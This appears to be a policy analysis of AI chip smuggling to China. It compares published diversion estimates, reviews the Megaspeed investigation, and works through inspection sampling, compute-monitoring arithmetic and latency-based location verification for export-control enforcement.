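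Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together 89 percent of the total.

Some smuggling never comes to light, so the model divides the known cases by a detection rate:

**total diverted = chips in known cases ÷ share of diversion detected**

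Epoch AI's middle value for the detection rate is 25 percent. It draws on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), not on evidence about chips. The rate is higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. That is a reasonable argument for a higher rate, but it gives no way to estimate how much higher.

At 25 percent, 282,000 becomes 1.13 million. Epoch AI's own median for this route is only about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, because it first reduces the allegations, counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then takes off about another 20 percent for inaccurate reports. With the midpoint of each range, the sum is roughly:

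106,000 (Supermicro) + 55,500 (Megaspeed) + 30,000 (the rest) = 191,500

191,500 × 0.80 = 153,200

The table divides both the full list and this reduced figure by different detection rates.

| Detection rate | Total from all allegations (H100-equivalents) | Total from the reduced figure (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 613,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
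| 80% | 353,000 | 192,000 |

The total at 10 percent is eight times the total at 80 percent, and no other input on this route affects the total nearly as much. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, also says that it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent of the smuggling is hidden.

Epoch AI gives two upper limits for the detection rate. The main text has a range of 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25, while a footnote has 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5. Both medians suggest that the model uses 60. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve that Epoch AI uses for the number of sellers, its median is the square root of the product of the two limits, which is 24.5 percent for 10 and 60, and 28.3 percent for 10 and 80. But the published result fits 80 better. Dividing 153,200 by 28.3 percent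 gives 541,000, close to the reported 530,000, while dividing by 24.5 percent gives 625,000. This second check relies on rough midpoints, so it doesn't settle which limit the model uses. The choice mainly affects the low end of the estimate, since a higher detection rate means fewer hidden chips.

A fixed detection rate also makes the model's estimate very sensitive to new discoveries. If prosecutors uncovered another 50,000 H100-equivalents, a model with a 25 percent detection rate would add 200,000 to the total. But the discovery might mean that investigators were finding a larger share of the smuggling than before, in which case the total should rise by less.

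### Counting sellers in China

The second method multiplies the number of vendors selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It adapts a method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. For 2024, both models assume 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle values on a lognormal curve are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips:

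75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips

The extremes are much further apart. The total would be under 8,000 chips if 38 vendors sold 204 each, and 1.8 million if 150 vendors sold 12,000 each.

Sales per vendor are the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist calculate from news reports that the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, which would mean 15,000 for 75 vendors. They set the range much higher because reporters also described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger operations may have escaped notice. The higher range is plausible, but most of the 117,000 chips in the estimate come from an assumption about large sellers rather than from observed sales.

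Epoch AI widened the ranges for 2025 and allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when American restrictions on the H20 pushed Chinese buyers toward smuggled chips. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million worth in that period. The model then adds chips that buyers smuggled in themselves. If 82 percent of smuggled chips go through vendors, the 117,000 in the example become about 143,000. After converting chips to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI gets a median of about 700,000 for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

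### Combining the two results

Epoch AI averages random draws from the diversion and resale estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments state specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure.

This happens because both distributions have a long tail of high values. Suppose each route had three equally likely results of 300,000, 600,000 and 1.8 million. The median for each route would be 600,000, but the median of their average would be 1.05 million, because one high draw pulls the average up. Averaging also narrows the range, since an extreme result from one route is usually paired with a more ordinary one from the other.

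The narrower range is justified only if the two estimation methods have different sources of error, but they share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and some of Gate of the Era's servers may also be the same ones described in the Supermicro indictment. The range should therefore probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist's own median estimate, for 2024 alone, is about 140,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. In October 2023 they had given even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips that year, so their median estimate rose about elevenfold as reports came in.

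Besides small vendors, the paper's model includes cloud companies that buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40 to 99 percent of them. It assigns only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using both methods on a large scale in 2024. The paper acknowledges that it focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably understated the difficulties.

They did find some separate support in Chinese online marketplaces, where they counted 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. At those averages, all the listings together would offer nearly 100,000 chips. However, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers could have been advertising the same stock.

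ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were diverted in 2024 and 2025, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. It adds the CNAS figure of 140,000 for 2024 to its own simulation's estimate of 312,000 for 2025. Before the Supermicro charges, the same simulation had given 240,000.

The CNAS figure counts chips, but ChinaTalk treats it as a count of H100-equivalents, assuming that smugglers mostly moved H100s and H200s. Epoch AI converts it to 103,000 H100-equivalents because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are A100s, which are much weaker. With Epoch AI's figure, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100-equivalents.

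| Median estimate | Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Chips | 140,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI | Chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist, converted | H100-equivalents | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's yearly medians don't add up exactly to its totals, which is normal for skewed distributions. Its 2025 figure is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

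Counts of chips are easy to confuse with totals in H100-equivalents. Tavenner cites an estimate of "over 450,000" smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, which could be either Epoch AI's count of chips or ChinaTalk's total in H100-equivalents.

The three estimates are similar but far from independent. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS and uses a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's resale route uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales in 2024. All three rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. Only Epoch AI's diversion route offers a substantially different check, and it depends on a detection rate taken from other crimes.

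### What the totals leave out

The largest omission is computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which has generally been legal. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about 1 million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that an American agency was mapping these rentals. Adding them to the smuggling total would make sense for measuring China's access to AI, but not for finding missing chips, because a rented chip in Malaysia can be exactly where its owner declared it.

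Chips diverted to other countries are missing too. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that say they resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. Epoch AI's case list also leaves out the TSMC dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo.

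### Evidence from later in 2026

Later reports conflict on whether Megaspeed's chips are accounted for. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that after visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had found "substantially" all of them. Nvidia didn't say how many were in those warehouses, and two data center operators that it said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia did find every chip, removing Megaspeed from the rough calculation at a 25 percent detection rate would cut the estimate from 613,000 diverted chips to 435,000.

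Grunewald cites a report in The Information that an executive linked to Megaspeed helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and some of the chips may already be on Epoch AI's list of cases under other names. If the report is accurate, this one network moved more chips than all the cases on that list combined.

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on vendors or detection rates. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $31,000 per chip, the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips. Malaysia alone would then account for roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's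 count, although some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips.

The highest estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 10 to 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 860,000 to 1.2 million chips, or fewer if the figure includes cooling. The estimate may also include chips that arrived in 2026, so it does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025.

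Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that manufacturing countries consistently ship many more GPUs than data centers outside China report installing. This is a crude version of the balance, so chips in storage or in unreported data centers also look missing. Their firm sells the underlying data, so outsiders can't easily check it. A small oversight in this kind of subtraction can change the result a lot. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in how it subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. The error had inflated its "Other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents.

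Nanos and colleagues also point to a large mismatch between Taiwanese and Chinese trade records, but they acknowledge that it can arise without anyone lying. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so the same server can appear under different trading partners. Their stronger evidence is that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

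### What a register would replace

A working register would replace several of these guesses with records. Grunewald and Fist propose that anyone who moves or sells more than 100 controlled chips in three months should report the transfer to BIS if it involves a foreign place or company. The report would list each chip's serial number and model, its new owner and site, and whether anyone had declared it lost. Estimates would no longer depend on an assumed mix of A100s, H100s and B200s, or on an assumed price for converting invoices into chips. A vendor selling 17 chips a month, the low end of the CNAS range, would still fall below the reporting threshold.

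Epoch AI's diversion route to an estimate starts from allegations. A count of registered chips missing from their declared sites would replace those allegations, but investigators would still have to work out how many of the missing chips had gone to China.

A register could also help measure the detection rate. Suppose investigators read the identifiers of 200 smuggled chips on sale in China and found that inspectors had already reported 50 of them missing. The detection rate for that sample would be 25 percent, an estimate based on data about chips rather than tax evasion. The sample would not be perfectly representative, because a large buyer with its own front company has no reason to put its chips on the market.

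## Counting chips in data centers

Inspectors can report a chip missing only after someone has gone to its declared site and failed to find it. Of all the parts of the balance, this physical count depends least on paperwork and interferes most with the owner's business.

### What inspectors do

The owner first declares an inventory that lists each accelerator's identifier and its position, down to the rack, server and slot. The owner has to fix this list before learning which chips the inspector wants to see. The inspector then picks entries at random, the owner takes the inspector to those positions, and the inspector reads the identifiers from the chips themselves. A short deadline helps, because an owner who has a day to produce a chip can have it driven in from somewhere else.

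Shavit describes three checks on each chip. The inspector confirms that the serial number matches the list, reads the chip's activity logs, and looks for signs of tampering. Only the first check is needed to detect diversion, because it shows that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. The other two are for agreements about AI training, where an owner might keep every chip in place but falsify the logs. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but most such attacks leave physical damage that is very hard to hide.

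At a site with a few hundred chips, the inspector can reasonably read every one, but this takes too long at larger sites. Shavit assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, verifying the invented country's 1,400,000 chips would take 1,400 inspectors a year. Reading only the identifiers would be much faster. Software can query a whole hall in minutes, but an answer that arrives over the owner's network could come from a chip in another building. A reasonable compromise is to query every chip by software and then connect directly to a random sample of servers.

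A count shows only where the chips were that day. The suspects in the Taiwanese case, for instance, passed an inspection. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe inspectors who count the chips in a data center and then install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay there. A camera at a loading dock records which crates leave, though it cannot read chip identifiers. Each crate that leaves should match a departure in the data center's records.

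Inspectors can also put numbered seals on racks and check the seals on later visits instead of the chips. This is awkward for racks in use because technicians have to break the seals to make repairs. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year that IAPS cites, a rack of 72 accelerators would need a replacement accelerator about every three years, and technicians also have to replace fans, cables and power supplies. Seals suit servers in storage better, provided that somebody has switched the servers on and verified them first, since they might otherwise be replicas.

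Companies with several sites can try to show the same chips twice. Suppose a company declares 5,000 accelerators at each of two sites but has only 5,000 in total. If inspectors visit one site on Monday and the other on Thursday, the company can truck the servers over in between. Checking unique identifiers should expose this, because the second site's list names different chips, but the company could fool an inspector who reads only stickers by putting new ones on. Two teams inspecting both sites at the same time would find one of the halls empty. Simultaneous counts also help when two agencies keep separate lists, because the same genuine chip could appear on both.

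### How many chips to check

Suppose an owner declares N chips and d of them are absent. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − d/N, so the chance that n picks all turn out to be present is (1 − d/N)ⁿ. If the inspector wants a probability of at least p of finding one or more absent chips, the chance of missing them all can be no more than 1 − p:

(1 − d/N)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − d/N) ≤ ln(1 − p). Since ln(1 − d/N) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

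**n ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − d/N)**

The table applies this to an owner who declares 100,000 accelerators.

| Absent chips | Share absent | Checks for p = 90% | Checks for p = 95% | Checks for p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95 percent chance of detecting that chips are missing, the number of checks needed is about 3 divided by the share of chips missing. The full formula allows the inspector to pick the same chip twice. Without repeats, the number of checks needed falls from 2,995 to about 2,950.

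The size of the inventory hardly affects the number of checks needed if the share of missing chips stays the same. An inspector needs 299 checks to detect a 1 percent loss whether the owner has 100,000 chips or 10 million. But smugglers steal a certain number of chips, and that number is a smaller share of a larger stock, which makes the loss harder to detect. Detecting the invented country's 1,500 missing chips among 1,400,000 would take 2,795 checks.

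Finding an absent chip is also much easier than measuring the total loss. In those 2,795 checks, the inspector would expect to find about three chips absent, which would be consistent with a total loss of anywhere from about 300 to 4,400 chips. The sample can justify a full count, which the inspector would still need to measure the loss.

Reading all eight accelerators in each opened server would save inspectors effort but make them much less likely to notice missing servers. Checking 38 servers this way gives 304 identifiers, slightly more than the 299 in the table. But the diversion cases mostly involved whole servers, so a server's eight chips would usually be present or absent together, and the 304 identifiers would amount to only 38 independent picks. If 1 percent of the servers were gone, the chance of noticing the loss would fall from 95 percent to about 32 percent.

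Visiting only a few sites causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the owner spreads the 100,000 chips evenly over 50 sites, and half of the chips at one site are missing. That is 1 percent of the total, so 299 checks spread over all 50 sites would probably find the loss. If the inspectors instead save on travel by visiting five random sites and making about 60 checks at each, they have only a 10 percent chance of visiting the site with the missing chips.

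Checking a declared list, whether by sample or in full, cannot reveal chips that the owner left off it. Inspectors can also open racks at random and check whether the chips they find are on the list, much as financial auditors test a warehouse. This can reveal unlisted chips in a declared building, but not in an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviews and whistleblower programs, which could help find chips in both kinds of building. Sampling from the seller's records instead of the owner's declaration also helps.

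### Looking for forbidden training runs

Shavit's own sampling calculation is for a different problem. The owner may have every chip in its rack but have used some of them to train a model larger than the rules allow. In this scheme, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model in its memory, at random times. If an inspector finds one fingerprint from a forbidden run, that is enough to expose it. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is:

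**s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × Tₘ ÷ T**

H is the limit on computing operations for one training run, a is the number of operations a chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips on the list. Dividing H by a × T gives the smallest number of chips that could do the work within T days. Dividing that by C gives the share of listed chips involved, which corresponds to d/N in the simpler formula.

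The other factor accounts for the possibility that a chip in the run has not recorded a fingerprint yet. If a chip records f fingerprints a day on average and the monitoring period lasts Tₘ days, the chance that it has recorded at least one is 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ). At one fingerprint every ten days and a 30-day period, that chance is 95 percent. Fingerprints from before the run reaches the limit can't prove a violation, because the owner could still have stopped in time. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

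Shavit then estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need after several more years of growth. The estimate, made in 2023, assumes:

- 10 million chips worldwide, more than five times the stock of 2022
- chips three times as fast as an H100
- a limit of about 10²⁵ operations
- a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end

Together, about 1,270 of these chips, or roughly one in every 7,900, could do 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. The formula gives about 19,000 inspections a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector does 1,000 inspections a year, that takes 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

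The stock has since grown faster than the estimate allowed for. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips is already twice Shavit's 10 million. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that SpaceXAI alone was nearing 1.44 million GPUs. Shavit's figures imply that the whole world had fewer than 2 million chips in 2022. With 20.2 million chips and the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives about 468,000 inspections a year and 468 inspectors, which would still be a small organization by the standards of international bodies.

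The number of inspections depends more on the training limit than on the number of chips. For 10 million H100s, Shavit calculates that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take about 77,000 inspections a year, compared with 6,000 for runs about 13 times larger and 58 for runs about 1,300 times larger. A very large run uses so many chips that almost any sample will include one of them. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with less computation, so governments may want a lower limit. Lowering it tenfold would raise the original estimate to about 2,320 inspectors.

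A government could also spread a forbidden training run over several firms so that each contributed only a few chips. To address this, Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the whole world's stock, as the estimate of 232 inspectors assumes. This sampling would also help detect diversion, because with 19,000 random checks a month, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of noticing if about 1,600 of the 10 million listed chips were missing.

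### The Megaspeed case

No one has made a public count of this kind at a company suspected of diversion. The closest case is the long dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider. It began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware. By 2024 it had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia GPUs within a year.

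Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show at least 136,000 imported GPUs, valued at $4.6 billion, according to Crypto News Navigator. That is about $34,000 each, a plausible price for data-center accelerators. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. At the same average price, the other 50,000 would be worth about $1.7 billion.

Megaspeed rents computing power to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, at many of its sites in Southeast Asia. These rentals don't explain any of the gap, because the chips stay in the data center and should have been in the catalogue.

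Nvidia said that Megaspeed had other chips in warehouses and that these had not gone to China. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them. That could be true, but $1.7 billion is a lot of equipment to keep in storage.

Financial records cannot settle the matter either. Reuters reviewed internal documents covering about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears in many of them. The total mixes contracts with deposits, loans and linked transactions, so dividing it by the price of a chip would not give a meaningful chip count.

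American officials noticed early that imports did not match the capacity of Megaspeed's disclosed data centers, Tom's Hardware reports. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

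Nvidia looked into Megaspeed before and after selling to it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees that Megaspeed's lack of revenue and its ownership structure had raised no concerns during the initial review. Teter also described a later review of whether the hardware had reached the customer and destination in the sales paperwork, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). The first review seems hard to defend, because a seller should ask who is paying when a company without revenue orders billions of dollars' worth of chips.

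On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex, to the Entity List. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that a diversion occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*, 2026). A Republican senator is demanding Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told Nvidia (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

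Singapore's inquiry is narrower because it concerns only Singaporean law. Police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The government barred her from returning to Singapore. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that the investigation of Megaspeed was continuing, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

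EconoTimes reported that, as of December 7, both countries' investigations were still active and neither country had charged Megaspeed. But American prosecutors have linked the company to the Supermicro case. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle much of the dispute if the firm compared the GPUs it found with identifiers from Nvidia and the server makers. Comparing them with Megaspeed's own inventory would be far less useful, because chips removed from both the warehouse and the inventory would not appear to be missing.

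### Seven checks

A much smaller test could have exposed the original gap. Suppose an inspector had a list of all 136,000 imported GPUs and asked to see some of them, chosen at random, at Megaspeed's data centers. About 50,000 of the 136,000, or 36.8 percent, were not in Nvidia's catalogue:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.368) ≈ 6.5

Seven checks would therefore be enough for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one chip that was not at a catalogued site. A chip's absence from those sites would not prove smuggling, because Megaspeed might take the inspector to a warehouse, unbox the right server and switch it on. But Megaspeed would have to produce that particular chip, which is a much stricter test than saying that the chips missing from those sites are in storage.

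A slightly larger sample could also test Nvidia's later statement. If all but 5,000 of the 136,000 chips were in data centers or warehouses, 80 checks would probably find at least one of the missing 5,000.

Nobody could have made even seven random checks. The customs records gave outsiders a quantity and a value, but a random check needs a list of identifiers. Tom's Hardware points out that individual accelerators become much harder to trace once they ship inside complete servers. Nvidia and the server makers could perhaps have compiled a list from their sales records, but they had no public register to put it in and no power to enter a customer's buildings. When Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect boxed servers, Nvidia could only stop selling to it. American agents could ask for sales records, but they needed Singapore's help to visit the company, and the imports in the customs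 data had gone to Malaysia and Indonesia.

### Access, downtime and trade secrets

Inspectors therefore need a right of entry before there is a dispute. For export controls, this could be a condition of the license or the sales contract. At present even licensed sales may go unchecked. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Teter knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where the H200s it shipped had ended up.

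An agreement between states would have to include the right to inspect. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that getting access may be politically difficult, but note that physical inspections could start immediately, whereas many technical alternatives need years of research. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for the same right in the United States. That precedent is encouraging, but governments own their missiles, while most AI chips belong to private companies that compete with one another. Shavit also argues that refusing an inspection should count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit. This works only if the rules specify in advance what the owner must show, because a company can have good reasons to turn away an unexpected visitor.

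The checks would cause little downtime. If an inspector makes 299 checks a year at a data center with 100,000 accelerators, and each check takes an eight-chip server offline for two days, the site loses 4,784 chip-days out of 36.5 million, or about 0.013 percent of its annual capacity. Shavit thinks operators would accept a system that added 1 percent to the cost of training far more readily than one that added 20 percent, and these checks would add much less than 1 percent.

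Removing one server for inspection at the wrong moment could stall a large training run, because thousands of chips work in step. The operator may reasonably want time to save its work and bring in a spare, but a dishonest operator could use that time to bring in a missing chip. Inspectors can avoid most of this conflict by reading the chip's identifier at once, while the server stays in place, and waiting until the operator is ready before examining anything for tampering.

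Trade secrets are harder to protect during a visit. The inspector needs only identifiers and positions but will also see the cooling, the network and the layout of the hall. In 2023, when eight-chip servers were the norm, Shavit suggested that owners who don't want visitors could remove the storage drives from a server and send the server to a neutral inspection site. This would be less practical for a rack that weighs nearly two tons.

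Inspecting a chip at a neutral site also provides evidence that the owner can still get hold of it, but not of where it came from. That may be enough for Shavit's purpose, since the logs and any signs of tampering travel with the chip. It is much weaker evidence for an export-control agency, whose inspectors have to see the chip at its declared location to detect diversion. Otherwise, a company with servers in both Malaysia and China could send a chip from China and say that it came from Malaysia.

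Inspectors may also need to visit many more sites in the future. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let sites with around 5,000 chips each take part in one large run, so a determined government might have to open even fairly small data centers to inspection. Each additional site means more travel, more local secrets to protect and another place to staff during a simultaneous count, even if the total number of chips stays the same.

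## Checking location between counts

If inspectors come once a year, an owner who ships a server to China right after a count has almost a year before anyone looks for it. The wait for any particular chip is far longer if inspectors check only a sample. With 299 checks a year in a data center with 100,000 accelerators, they would check a given chip about once every 334 years. Between checks, the chip's entry in the register is based on the owner's last report.

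A remote check could locate every connected chip once a day, but only roughly, so it could not replace the count. With daily checks, though, a chip could no longer disappear for months without anyone noticing.

### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to locating chips because GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and smugglers could fake them (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Most proposals instead measure how long a message takes to travel, following IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024).

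A trusted "landmark" server at a known place runs the attestation check, in which the chip signs a random number with its device key, and notes how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the delay puts a cap on the distance:

**maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond**

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, that is 10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 km.

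Suppose the register lists the chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is next door in Singapore. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer. A reply in 10 milliseconds rules China out. The same reply to a server in Bangkok would not, because Bangkok is only a little over 800 km from the Chinese border. (Radio links can approach 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would draw the circle at 1,500 km. The conclusion for Singapore would still hold.)

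The delay in a chip's response can rule out a location much more easily than it can show exactly where the chip is, because signals have a maximum speed but many things can slow them down. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call this one-sided evidence. A short delay shows that the chip is near the server, but a long one proves very little because the owner can add delay at will. For example, a chip in Johor on a bad connection and a chip in Guangzhou could both answer a server in Singapore in 60 milliseconds.

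Several servers can narrow down a chip's location more than one can. Each server gives a circle that the chip must be inside, so the chip must lie where all the circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. Alpay and Alpay tried this on rented GPUs, using public measurement points with published coordinates. For a machine in Sofia, 30 points gave usable times, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine distant cities, including Sydney and New York, but not Reykjavik.

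A B200 gave a much tighter result. Of the 169 points that measured it, one recorded an impossibly short delay, probably because its published position was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center. The round trip to the nearest point took 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of that point. For a V100, an older Nvidia accelerator with fewer measurement points nearby, the result was 270 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a location service built on internet delays, reports accuracy within 100 km for a large part of the area it covers. Any of these results would usually be precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between data centers in Johor.

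### Overhead and server spacing

In practice, messages queue at routers and take detours, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If the chip is 100 km from the server, and the round trip includes 1 millisecond of travel and 6 milliseconds of other delays, the formula gives 700 km. This is still a correct upper limit on the distance, but a less useful one.

It is safer to leave the usual 6 milliseconds of overhead in the calculation and move the server closer than to subtract the overhead, because a smuggler may have less of it than an honest owner. IAPS warns that private fiber lines and fast interconnections could shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. With 6 milliseconds subtracted, a chip on a very direct line could be up to 600 km beyond the calculated limit.

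How close the server must be to the chip depends on the quality of the network. An online post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, gives an example in which the reply must arrive within 6 milliseconds. At full fiber speed, that limit rules out any chip more than 600 km from the server. But if the real network takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometer each way, six times as long, only chips within 100 km can meet the limit, and a chip 150 km away would fail even if it were where its owner said it was.

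IAPS estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud, so the network may already be largely available to rent. Satellite links could help where data centers are far from any trusted server, but owners would have to install antennas and someone would have to pay for the service.

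The servers also have to be trustworthy, because anyone who controls a landmark can report any delay they choose. In designs where the chip does the timing, the servers must prove their identity to the chip as well. Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that a private data center can impersonate Google's servers and make one appear to be 5 milliseconds away.

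### Switched-off chips and stolen keys

A chip can't respond to a location check while it is in a crate, so the method doesn't work during shipping and storage. This is a serious gap, since most known diversions seem to have happened before anyone installed the chips at the declared site. Requiring every accelerator to respond within 60 days of delivery would narrow the gap. Under that rule, thousands of replies would have been missing from the servers that Supermicro sold to Company-1.

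A stolen key is harder to deal with. Suppose a smuggler copies the key out of a chip, sends the chip to China and leaves a cheap computer holding the key in Johor. The computer responds in 2 milliseconds with a valid signature, so nothing in the exchange looks wrong. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem with remote location checks.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) lists focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might extract a key from a chip. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features, which hold the keys, to withstand advanced physical attacks. Few resellers own such equipment, and copying keys from thousands of chips would be slow.

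Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by small physical differences instead. Their program has the GPU's many processors increase a shared counter at the same time. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from one GPU to another because no two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike. Before sale, the maker would record each GPU's results for a large set of random starting numbers. The server would later request the result for a different starting number each time.

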